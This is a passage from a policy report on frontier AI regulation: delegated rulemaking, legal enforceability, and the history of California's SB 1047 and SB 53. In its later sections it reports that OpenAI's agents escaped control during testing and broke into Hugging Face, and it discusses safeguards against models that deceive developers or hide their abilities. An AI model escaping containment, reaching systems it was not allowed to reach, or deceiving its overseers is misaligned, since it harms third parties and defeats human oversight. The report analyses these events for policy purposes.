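| Without a default | 62 | 24 | 39% |

The one default counted as a failure was nearly a success. The EPA met the deadline for 147 of the 150 requests to exempt particular wastes from control, and the temporary exemptions for the other three ended automatically.

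Four cases are too few to prove much. Congress probably attached defaults to the rules it cared about most, and the EPA might have hurried those anyway. The ban on dumping untreated waste on land gives better evidence because its defaults varied in severity. The EPA had to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes in three batches. If it failed to set a standard on time for a waste in the first two batches, companies could keep putting that waste in landfills under certain conditions, including certifying that they had no practical alternative. From May 8, 1990, land disposal of any waste without a standard would be illegal.

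EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) covered only "certain" of the wastes in the first batch. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Waste Disposal Deadlines Approaching* counts the deadlines for both early batches, which carried a mild default, as missed. The agency finished the work only under the severe default for the last batch, issuing that rule on May 8, 1990, the day of the deadline (EPA 1990).

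A severe default also gives companies that expect a lenient rule a reason to press the agency to finish it. They gain nothing from delay if the default is a ban, but they would hope for delay if the default were weaker than the likely rule.

The deadlines set back some other work. Congress had set no deadline for cleaning up contaminated sites, and about 2,500 facilities may have been leaking. GAO found that the EPA had put tasks with deadlines first and that the clean-up could last until 2025. The director of the waste office also said she had suspended work on several wastes that did have deadlines, because she thought it would take too many staff for too little benefit.

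The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes two other kinds of default. Under a 1990 food-labelling law, the agency's proposed rules would become final if it missed the deadline. Another law withheld part of an agency's budget. *Agency Delay* concludes that defaults appear fairly effective, while ordinary deadlines speed agencies up by only a few months on average. But one case study of defaults found that officials neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to resolve some of the scientific questions.

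For frontier AI, legislators would need a default they could defend without the agency's help. A test score would be a poor choice, but a two-person rule for copying model weights could apply for years without much harm if the agency never wrote a better one.

### Missed deadlines under Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, required almost 400 rules from several regulators. The law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress. Its figures for the end of 2011 appear in ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012), and its later figures appear in its own *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

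| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Final rule in place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 | 25.5% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 | 54.6% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 77.5% |

InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) explains that the firm counted a deadline as missed only if the rule was still unfinished on the day of the count. A rule three years late therefore counted as "met" once the regulator finished it. The table still shows that regulators were late with at least 149 of the first 200 rules. The total number of deadlines fell after 2014 because the firm revised its list of what the Act required.

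Six years after the Act, regulators had finished about 70% of the required rules and had not yet proposed another 20%. One of the unfinished rules was to limit bonuses that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. It was due in April 2011, and regulators were still issuing proposals for it in 2024.

Agencies working under the same statute also completed very different shares of their rules. By mid-2014, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had finished 50 of its 60 rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 42 of 95, according to Dodd-Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*. The SEC had more rules to write, and in 2011 a court had thrown out one of its rules for inadequate economic analysis, which probably made it more careful. A legislature choosing a regulator for frontier AI should therefore look at how many rules the agency has written recently and whether courts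 upheld them.

Still, regulators did better under Dodd-Frank than they had under section 112 before 1990, and eventually wrote most of the rules. But for several years companies had to plan without knowing what their duties would be. During a similar delay, a frontier AI law might apply to models that developers had already replaced.

### A short audit clause in Sarbanes-Oxley

Delegated detail can also be written fairly promptly but turn out badly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404, which has fewer than 200 words, requires the managers of a listed company to assess its internal controls over financial reporting (the checks that keep its accounts accurate). The company's auditor must "attest to, and report on" that assessment, following standards from a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

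The board adopted Auditing Standard No. 2, which ran to well over 100 pages with its appendices, in March 2004. It required auditors to judge how managers had carried out their assessment, then test the controls themselves and give their own opinion. Companies complained that auditors, afraid of missing something, tested trivial controls at great expense.

In 2003 the SEC estimated that managers' part of the work under section 404 would cost an average company $91,000 a year, not counting the auditor. Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the survey included auditors' fees and covered mostly large companies. Even so, hardly anyone who voted for section 404 can have expected costs on that scale.

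In 2007 the board replaced the standard with a shorter one, Auditing Standard No. 5. It required auditors to begin where a serious error was most likely, and it dropped the separate opinion on how managers had done their assessment. A 2009 SEC study found that average compliance costs for companies subject to the audit had fallen by about a fifth, though some of that drop may have come from growing experience with the process. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from this audit.

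Supporters of delegation can point out that the board corrected its own mistake without waiting for Congress. Critics can answer that companies paid for the mistake for three years, and that how much they had to do to comply depended on an audit standard. Both are right about section 404. The section was so brief that it left the board to determine the cost of compliance, but the Act at least made clear who was responsible for the standard and could fix it.

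### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the main case so far in which the detail delegated by a frontier AI law has been written. Article 56 of the AI Act called for codes to be ready by May 2, 2025, three months before the duties began. The AI Office started the work in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and other groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version on July 10, 2025.

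So the code was 69 days late and left companies 23 days before the duties applied. That is quick by the standards of Dodd-Frank. Article 56 also had a weak default. If no adequate code existed by August 2, 2025, the Commission was allowed, but not required, to impose common rules of its own. On August 1, the Commission and a board of member states' representatives accepted the code as adequate.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. In place of the Act's "without undue delay", it sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

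- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The five-day deadline doesn't require an injury, so it covers the kind of early warning that the American definitions miss.

The code is much less exact about how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must define levels of risk in advance, but each company chooses which level it will accept and must justify that choice to the AI Office. The drafters had a year and a great deal of expertise, and they mostly wrote rules about procedure, as the American legislators had.

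More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The drafting of the code is also relevant to the worry about who takes part after lawmakers vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access. The AI Office had reason to consult the companies closely because they would have to follow the code if they signed it, and they could decline to sign. Being able to decline gave them bargaining power that companies facing a binding rule don't have.

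### New York's office and the audit criteria

New York's RAISE Act lets its new office write rules "as needed", but sets no deadline and has no default if the office writes none. The Act's duties start on January 1, 2027, whether or not any rules exist. State procedure normally requires 60 days for public comment, so a rule proposed after early November 2026 could be ready in time only as an emergency measure. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislature a report that includes any recommendations for updating the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

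The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has written detailed technology rules before. In September 2016 it proposed a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, which took effect the following March. The regulation required companies to name a security chief, regularly try to break into their own systems, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. But the department had supervised banks and insurers for years and attacks on their computers were familiar, whereas its AI office has to build that experience from nothing.

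Illinois has required auditors to start work before anyone has written standards for them. Annual audits begin in 2028, and auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, such standards cover how auditors plan their work, gather evidence and stay independent, but not how to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

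Auditors will therefore depend on how precisely each company words its framework. An auditor can check the dates if a company has promised that outsiders will test every model for ten days, but if it has promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has to decide what that means or accept the company's view. The law firm Cooley warns clients that these audits involve complex judgments about catastrophic risk, and that the reports may show regulators where a company is weak. That gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

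Sarbanes-Oxley avoided part of this problem by naming the board that would write its audit standard. In Illinois, accounting bodies, specialist testing firms or the developers could end up writing one. If two auditors use different methods, the Illinois Act doesn't assign any official to choose between them.

One version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill from Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed letting the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Each organisation would write its own plan for testing and reducing risk, and the attorney general would decide whether the plan was good enough. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Because the private organisations would write the criteria, they might compete for customers by making certification easier unless the attorney general was strict.

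AB 1405, from Bauer-Kahan, concerned AI auditors. The version the Assembly passed in 2025 would require the state's Government Operations Agency to run a public register of auditors and take complaints about them. It also included rules on auditors' independence and reports. A register could help a company find an honest auditor, but the bill left open what an AI system must do to pass an audit.

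### What courts let agencies decide

Courts can strike down even a well-written rule. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision, which had helped federal agencies for 40 years by requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can still consider the agency's view.

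Congress can still delegate if it does so openly. It may authorise an agency to define a term, or use a word such as "appropriate" that plainly leaves the agency some choice. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the federal pesticide law, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one.

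Suppose a federal law required safety tests for every "frontier model" without defining the term. A developer could ask a judge to decide its best meaning, and the judge would treat the agency's definition as only one argument among several. If the law instead covered "any model that the Secretary designates by regulation as posing a serious risk to public safety", the judge would mostly ask whether the Secretary had applied that test reasonably. The agency could then revise its list as the technology changed, whereas under the first law it couldn't replace the meaning a court had settled on with a newer one.

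Vague wording has therefore become a riskier way to delegate federal power. It was already risky for decisions of great economic or political significance, because the major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before making them. Van Arsdale and Frazier think defining frontier AI could plausibly count as such a decision in some settings.

Even when Congress delegates openly, the nondelegation doctrine, which Schoenbrod hoped courts would revive, requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet in practice, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much lawmaking power since 1935. It rejected another challenge in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company helped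 calculate the charges that pay for the fund, and the Court accepted this because the agency kept the final decision. A federal AI law that relied on private auditors or standards bodies would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if a public agency had to approve their criteria.

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute on judicial review, so it doesn't govern how state courts review state agencies. California's courts give considerable respect to rules an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power, and less to its interpretations of statutes. Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2018 to forbid judges from deferring to agencies' interpretations.

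New York's courts often defer to an agency's expertise, but they strike down rules that make policy rather than fill in details. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down limits on indoor smoking that a public health council had imposed under a very broad mandate. The legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on such limits, and the court held that the council could not decide the question for it. In 2014 the same court used this reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

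That precedent could matter to the AI office. A rule explaining what developers must include in an incident report would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but a rule forbidding the release of models above a certain level of risk would be much more vulnerable. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the final version dropped that ban, so a developer could argue that the office was restoring by regulation what the legislature had removed.

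## Whether broad duties can be enforced

When neither an agency nor a court has spelled out what a broad duty requires, a prosecutor has to prove a breach of its general wording. SB 53 complicates this further because its central duty is to follow a document that the developer itself wrote. The first public dispute under the Act, which began within six weeks of its taking effect, was over what one of these documents meant.

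### The first dispute under SB 53

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model at that level might, for instance, carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

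A High rating requires safeguards. The ones in dispute are "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment" (Fortune, 2026). They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release.

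Midas reads the framework as requiring these safeguards whenever a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in a note in the system card that the framework requires them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. The note conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the cyber rating alone was enough, and OpenAI promised to make the meaning clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

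To win a case, the attorney general would have to establish three things.

| What the state would have to show | Its evidence | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The framework required the safeguards | Wording that OpenAI admits can give that impression | The company meant something narrower and said so on the day of release |
| The model met the condition that triggers them | OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity | The rating was a precaution, and the model lacked long-range autonomy |
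| The safeguards were missing | OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the safeguards report in question | The framework didn't call for that report in this case |

OpenAI has come close to conceding the last point, so the case would depend mostly on the first. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the state would have to prove that the model was autonomous enough. That would be difficult, because OpenAI says it has no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Midas points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led rankings for autonomous work. The state could also cite the system card, which reports that US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, but without a threshold nobody can say whether that is enough.

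The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since, and no court has ruled on which reading is right. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly put the same safeguards in place, Fortune reported.

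### Why a vague framework is safer for the company

Midas could make its complaint only because OpenAI had tied a particular rating to a particular safeguard. If OpenAI had promised "appropriate measures for each model", Midas would have had much less basis for a complaint.

Two other cases show the difference. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Anyone could see the mismatch, and xAI had to argue that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a set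 of reasoning puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had also run new ones. A prosecutor would have to argue about what counts as "material" and how much evaluation the promise required.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose two developers each make ten promises, and each has a 3% chance of breaking any one of them in a given year. The first developer's promises are exact enough for the state to prove every breach. The second's are so loose that the state could prove only one breach in ten. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one provable breach in a year is

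- 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, for the exact developer;
- 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%, for the vague one.

The two companies behave equally well, but the one that wrote careful promises faces almost nine times the risk of a penalty.

A company can also keep its detailed promises out of the binding document. Gallagher, a critic writing for the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before the Act took effect, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. She describes the SB 53 framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If she is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the voluntary policy without breaking its SB 53 framework. Anthropic could reply that a company will experiment more freely with a safety policy that its lawyers don't have to defend.

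Exact promises can also distort the judgments that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a commercially damaging slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

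A developer can also change its binding framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish the change, so outsiders may spend a month comparing a new model with promises that no longer apply. A change shouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but a company can present it as a clarification of what the framework always meant, and the Act has no test for distinguishing a clarification from a change.

A legislature could require developers to publish any weakening of a framework before it takes effect. It could also tell courts to interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance policies. That rule would help in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where the text has two possible meanings, but it would do little about a promise to take "appropriate" measures, which is undemanding under any interpretation.

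### What publication adds

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the dispute shows the law working. Midas found the apparent breach within days, using documents OpenAI had published. The company had to explain itself in public, and it can now be legally penalized for breaking its promises, which wasn't true a year earlier. Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie proposal, has said that the Act's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength while the technology is changing so fast.

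For large developers, SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers what they say about following their frameworks, even if those frameworks are vague. A large developer that promised only "appropriate testing" would still break the law if it claimed to have run tests it had skipped.

The Act's exception to that ban covers a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a spokeswoman announces that a model passed its safety tests, and engineers later find a fault in the tests. The exception probably protects the company if it had checked the tests properly. It doesn't if she knew about the fault, because she wasn't acting in good faith. If she believed the result but nobody had checked it, she made the statement in good faith, but it probably wasn't reasonable.

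This exception covers statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. A court that adopted Midas's reading might still excuse that statement as an honest and reasonable view of an unclear text. But OpenAI would have failed to follow its framework, and the Act has no good-faith exception for that.

Publication works less well when a company publishes little. The best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards fell short is its own description of its monitoring, and Midas would have had a weaker case if the system card had disclosed less. The ban on misleading statements prohibits a company from making false claims to hide a problem, but it doesn't always prohibit leaving the problem out.

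### Using general consumer law after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in apparently fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, and state attorneys general turned to older, much broader laws. On August 3, 2026, fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws. They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show it had the tests under control. None of the fifteen states has a frontier AI law like California's.

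California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. His press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. He sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI.

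The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. The state argues that the danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs any social value in unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

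Neither law requires the state to show harm as large as SB 53's definitions require. The state can also rely on a pattern of smaller events, such as the more than 80 losses of control over agents during testing that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office. Broad wording has therefore given prosecutors a way to bring a case over an incident that the specific reporting duty did not cover.

No court has ruled on the claims, so it is unclear whether they will succeed. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's courts have used several tests for an "unfair" practice in consumer cases. Nuisance rulings are also hard to predict. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies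 that had promoted lead paint decades earlier, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out one over opioid marketing.

The broad laws also haven't produced the information that a reporting duty would have. Four months after the break-in, the California Attorney General complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If SB 53 had clearly covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 15 days. A general duty lets the state punish conduct that nobody foresaw, but it works better alongside a specific duty to report.

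General consumer law reduces the advantage a company gets from writing a vague framework, but doesn't remove it. The allegation that OpenAI misled people depends on what it told them, so a company that had promised less would be less exposed to such a claim. Vague wording doesn't protect a company from the claims of unfairness and nuisance, because they don't depend on promises.

Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits brought their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If the case succeeds, a judge might have to decide how safe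 the development of frontier AI must be, with very little guidance from the legislature.

### The Commission's first information requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Around the start of September, it sent information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

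These requests don't mean that the Commission suspects a breach, although Mills calls them the first enforcement actions. A request is the mildest of the Commission's powers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines. By mid-November it didn't appear to have announced any of these further steps against a provider.

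The requests could still make the Act's broad duties easier to enforce. The Commission can find out how 30 companies evaluate their models before it has to say whether one company's method is "state of the art". It can also fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, which is usually easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. California's attorney general can ask questions too, but he has no standing staff of examiners for frontier AI, and his formal investigation of OpenAI came after the harm.

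### Northern Rock and British financial regulation

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013, tried to regulate largely through broad duties. Its eleven Principles for Businesses included duties to maintain "adequate financial resources" and to take reasonable care to control the firm's affairs, with adequate risk management. In April 2007 the FSA published a plan to rely more on these principles and less on its large rulebook. It thought that detailed rules encouraged firms to comply mechanically and quickly went out of date, and that a firm's managers were better placed to decide how to reach the right result.

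Five months later, savers queued outside the branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in Britain's first bank run since the nineteenth century. The bank had borrowed heavily in short-term markets to fund long-term mortgages, and it couldn't renew its borrowing when those markets froze that August. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

The official reviews mostly blamed weak supervision. In January 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called the bank's business model reckless and found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. The FSA's internal audit, published that March, found that supervisors had not followed up on the weakness in the bank's funding, that their managers had not checked their work properly, and that too few people were assigned to the bank. The FSA had let the gap between full risk assessments grow to three years and had not given the bank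 a programme of problems to fix. The auditors did not conclude that the principles had left the FSA powerless.

The Turner Review of March 2009, by the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, was more critical of the thinking behind the system. It found that the FSA had trusted markets and company boards to control risk, and had checked firms' procedures more closely than the soundness of their businesses. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said the same month that a principles-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. A regulator can have broad principles and still question firms closely, but one that adopts principles because it thinks managers know best may be slow to overrule them.

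More detailed rules would not necessarily have saved Northern Rock. Shortly before the run, the FSA allowed the bank to calculate its capital with its own models under the detailed Basel II rules. This reduced the capital it had to hold, and the bank raised its dividend. Those rules dealt with capital, but the bank failed because it ran out of funding.

The FSA could enforce its principles when it tried. In 2005 it fined Citigroup for a disruptive series of bond trades, relying on the principles that required firms to act with skill and care and to control their business properly. In 2011 the High Court held that banks could owe customers compensation under the principles for mis-sold insurance, even if the banks had followed the specific rules. But after Northern Rock collapsed, the FSA fined former executives over false figures for mortgage arrears, a much narrower wrong than running a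 bank recklessly.

The FSA missed the problem even though it had supervisors, access to the bank and the power to intervene. SB 53 does not provide for such a supervisor.

### Fair notice before punishment

Courts may refuse to punish a company for breaking a broad duty if the company couldn't reasonably have known what the duty required. In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires that a law give people fair notice of what it forbids and not be so vague that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Judges apply these requirements more strictly to criminal law than to business regulation, and they worry less about vagueness when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

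A regulator can be unable to fine a company for breaking an unclear rule, even when a court accepts the regulator's reading of it. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's reading of a rule on the disposal of toxic chemicals but set aside the fine because the company could not have identified that reading beforehand.

A developer has less reason to complain about unclear wording when it wrote the framework itself. But a court could still prefer Midas's reading of OpenAI's framework and decline to penalise the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's reading was reasonable at the time. The decision would give developers clear notice for later releases. The first case under a broad duty may therefore settle what the duty means without punishing anyone, which matters if the first breach is a catastrophe.

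A federal appeals court rejected this objection to general consumer law in 2015. After hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, the Federal Trade Commission sued the company for "unfair" data security under a statute that doesn't mention computers. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what level of security the law required. The court held that the company had fair notice if it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and that it could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in. By that reasoning, OpenAI may have a stronger argument that it lacked notice for its first escape than for any later one.

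Regulators can give companies notice without writing a full set of rules. They can publish guidance and explain earlier settlements. A statute can also require regulators to warn a company exactly what to fix, and allow a penalty only if the company doesn't fix it. That protects companies from surprise, but it lets each of them violate the law once without a penalty.

Even when the state proves a breach of a broad duty, the resulting order has to be specific. In 2018 another federal appeals court struck down an order telling LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme, because neither the company nor a judge could tell what would satisfy it. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but Bonta would face the same practical problem if he won. An order to test models safely would specify very little, so his lawyers would probably have to propose exact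 terms, such as which networks an agent may reach during a test and who must be watching.

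## Which bills pass and how they change afterwards

An exact duty may be easier to enforce than a broad one, but first it has to become law. Sponsors of AI bills have repeatedly dropped provisions to win votes or a governor's signature. Companies may oppose a bill because of what it would cost them, and that depends on how strict it is, which is separate from how detailed it is. Detail may therefore not be the reason such bills fail to pass, though people often say it is.

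### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated how companies train and release frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill's requirements as of that June. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage, and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, an accredited auditor would have had to certify that the developer complied.

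These duties were strict but mostly imprecise. The safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk, and the developer chose the tests that would show this. A company could fairly have complained both that the bill demanded too much and that it didn't say how much was enough.

The final bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. Given the bill's $100 million cost threshold for models trained from scratch, the caps for those models would have started at $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. But the attorney general could have sought these penalties only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 has a much lower cap of $1 million, but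 its penalties apply even to violations that harm nobody, such as filing a report late.

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the legislature sent the final bill to Governor Newsom in August 2024. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a threat to open-source models. The committee had responded to the open-source objection by pointing out that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It also considered the duties affordable, because developers already claimed to do most of what the bill required. But a voluntary practice becomes riskier for a company once the state can penalise lapses.

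Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later reproduced much of his message. He objected that:

- the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous;
- it imposed strict duties on large models even when people used them for basic tasks;
- regulation had to adapt to a young technology;
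- the bill did not rest on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

The first three reasons for the veto don't explain very well why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold, limits its heavier duties to companies with high revenue, and makes no exception for basic tasks. It is also harder to adapt, because SB 1047 would have let a new state board update which models it covered, whereas California now has to pass another bill. The clearest difference is that SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, ban on release, audit requirement or penalty tied to training cost. SB 1047's strictness therefore probably did more to cause the veto than its exact wording did. Newsom's call for better evidence may have been a separate reason, and by the time he signed SB 53, a working group of academics had given him a report on frontier AI policy.

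### What SB 53 gave up

Senator Scott Wiener's second bill was still narrow when it passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in 2025, so that vote is little evidence of support for safety duties. Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans in July, after the Senate had voted, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter and approved it 10 to 0. It added yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a duty to disclose danger thresholds, and 24-hour warnings of imminent threats. By September the bill was back before the committee with most of these additions narrowed or removed, based on a comparison of the committee's list of changes with the July text.

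| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | Enacted | What the change mainly reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None | Strictness and cost |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | The threat of enforcement |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million | The number of companies |
| Assessments of risk from in-house use | Published | Confidential summary to the state | Publicity |
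| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees | The number of people protected |
| Safety plan | Describes procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Detail |
| Outside testers | Report how long they had with the model and what limits they worked under | Report the extent of their involvement | Detail |

The last two changes made the bill less exact. The others removed a duty, a penalty, an audience or a group of companies. Exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith also made the bill somewhat less exact, because it replaced a flat prohibition with a test that requires judgment, but the exemption mainly made the bill more forgiving.

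*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor's office also helped shape the final text. In the official signing announcement, Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Governor of California, 2025). A governor who has already vetoed one bill can get concessions that legislators wouldn't have made to each other.

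Even after these concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They said a $1 million fine was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to the bill's "highly detailed requirements" about what companies had to publish. But they wanted the whistleblower section to be more specific about when an employee could report a company. They asked for a "brightline threshold" because people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger".

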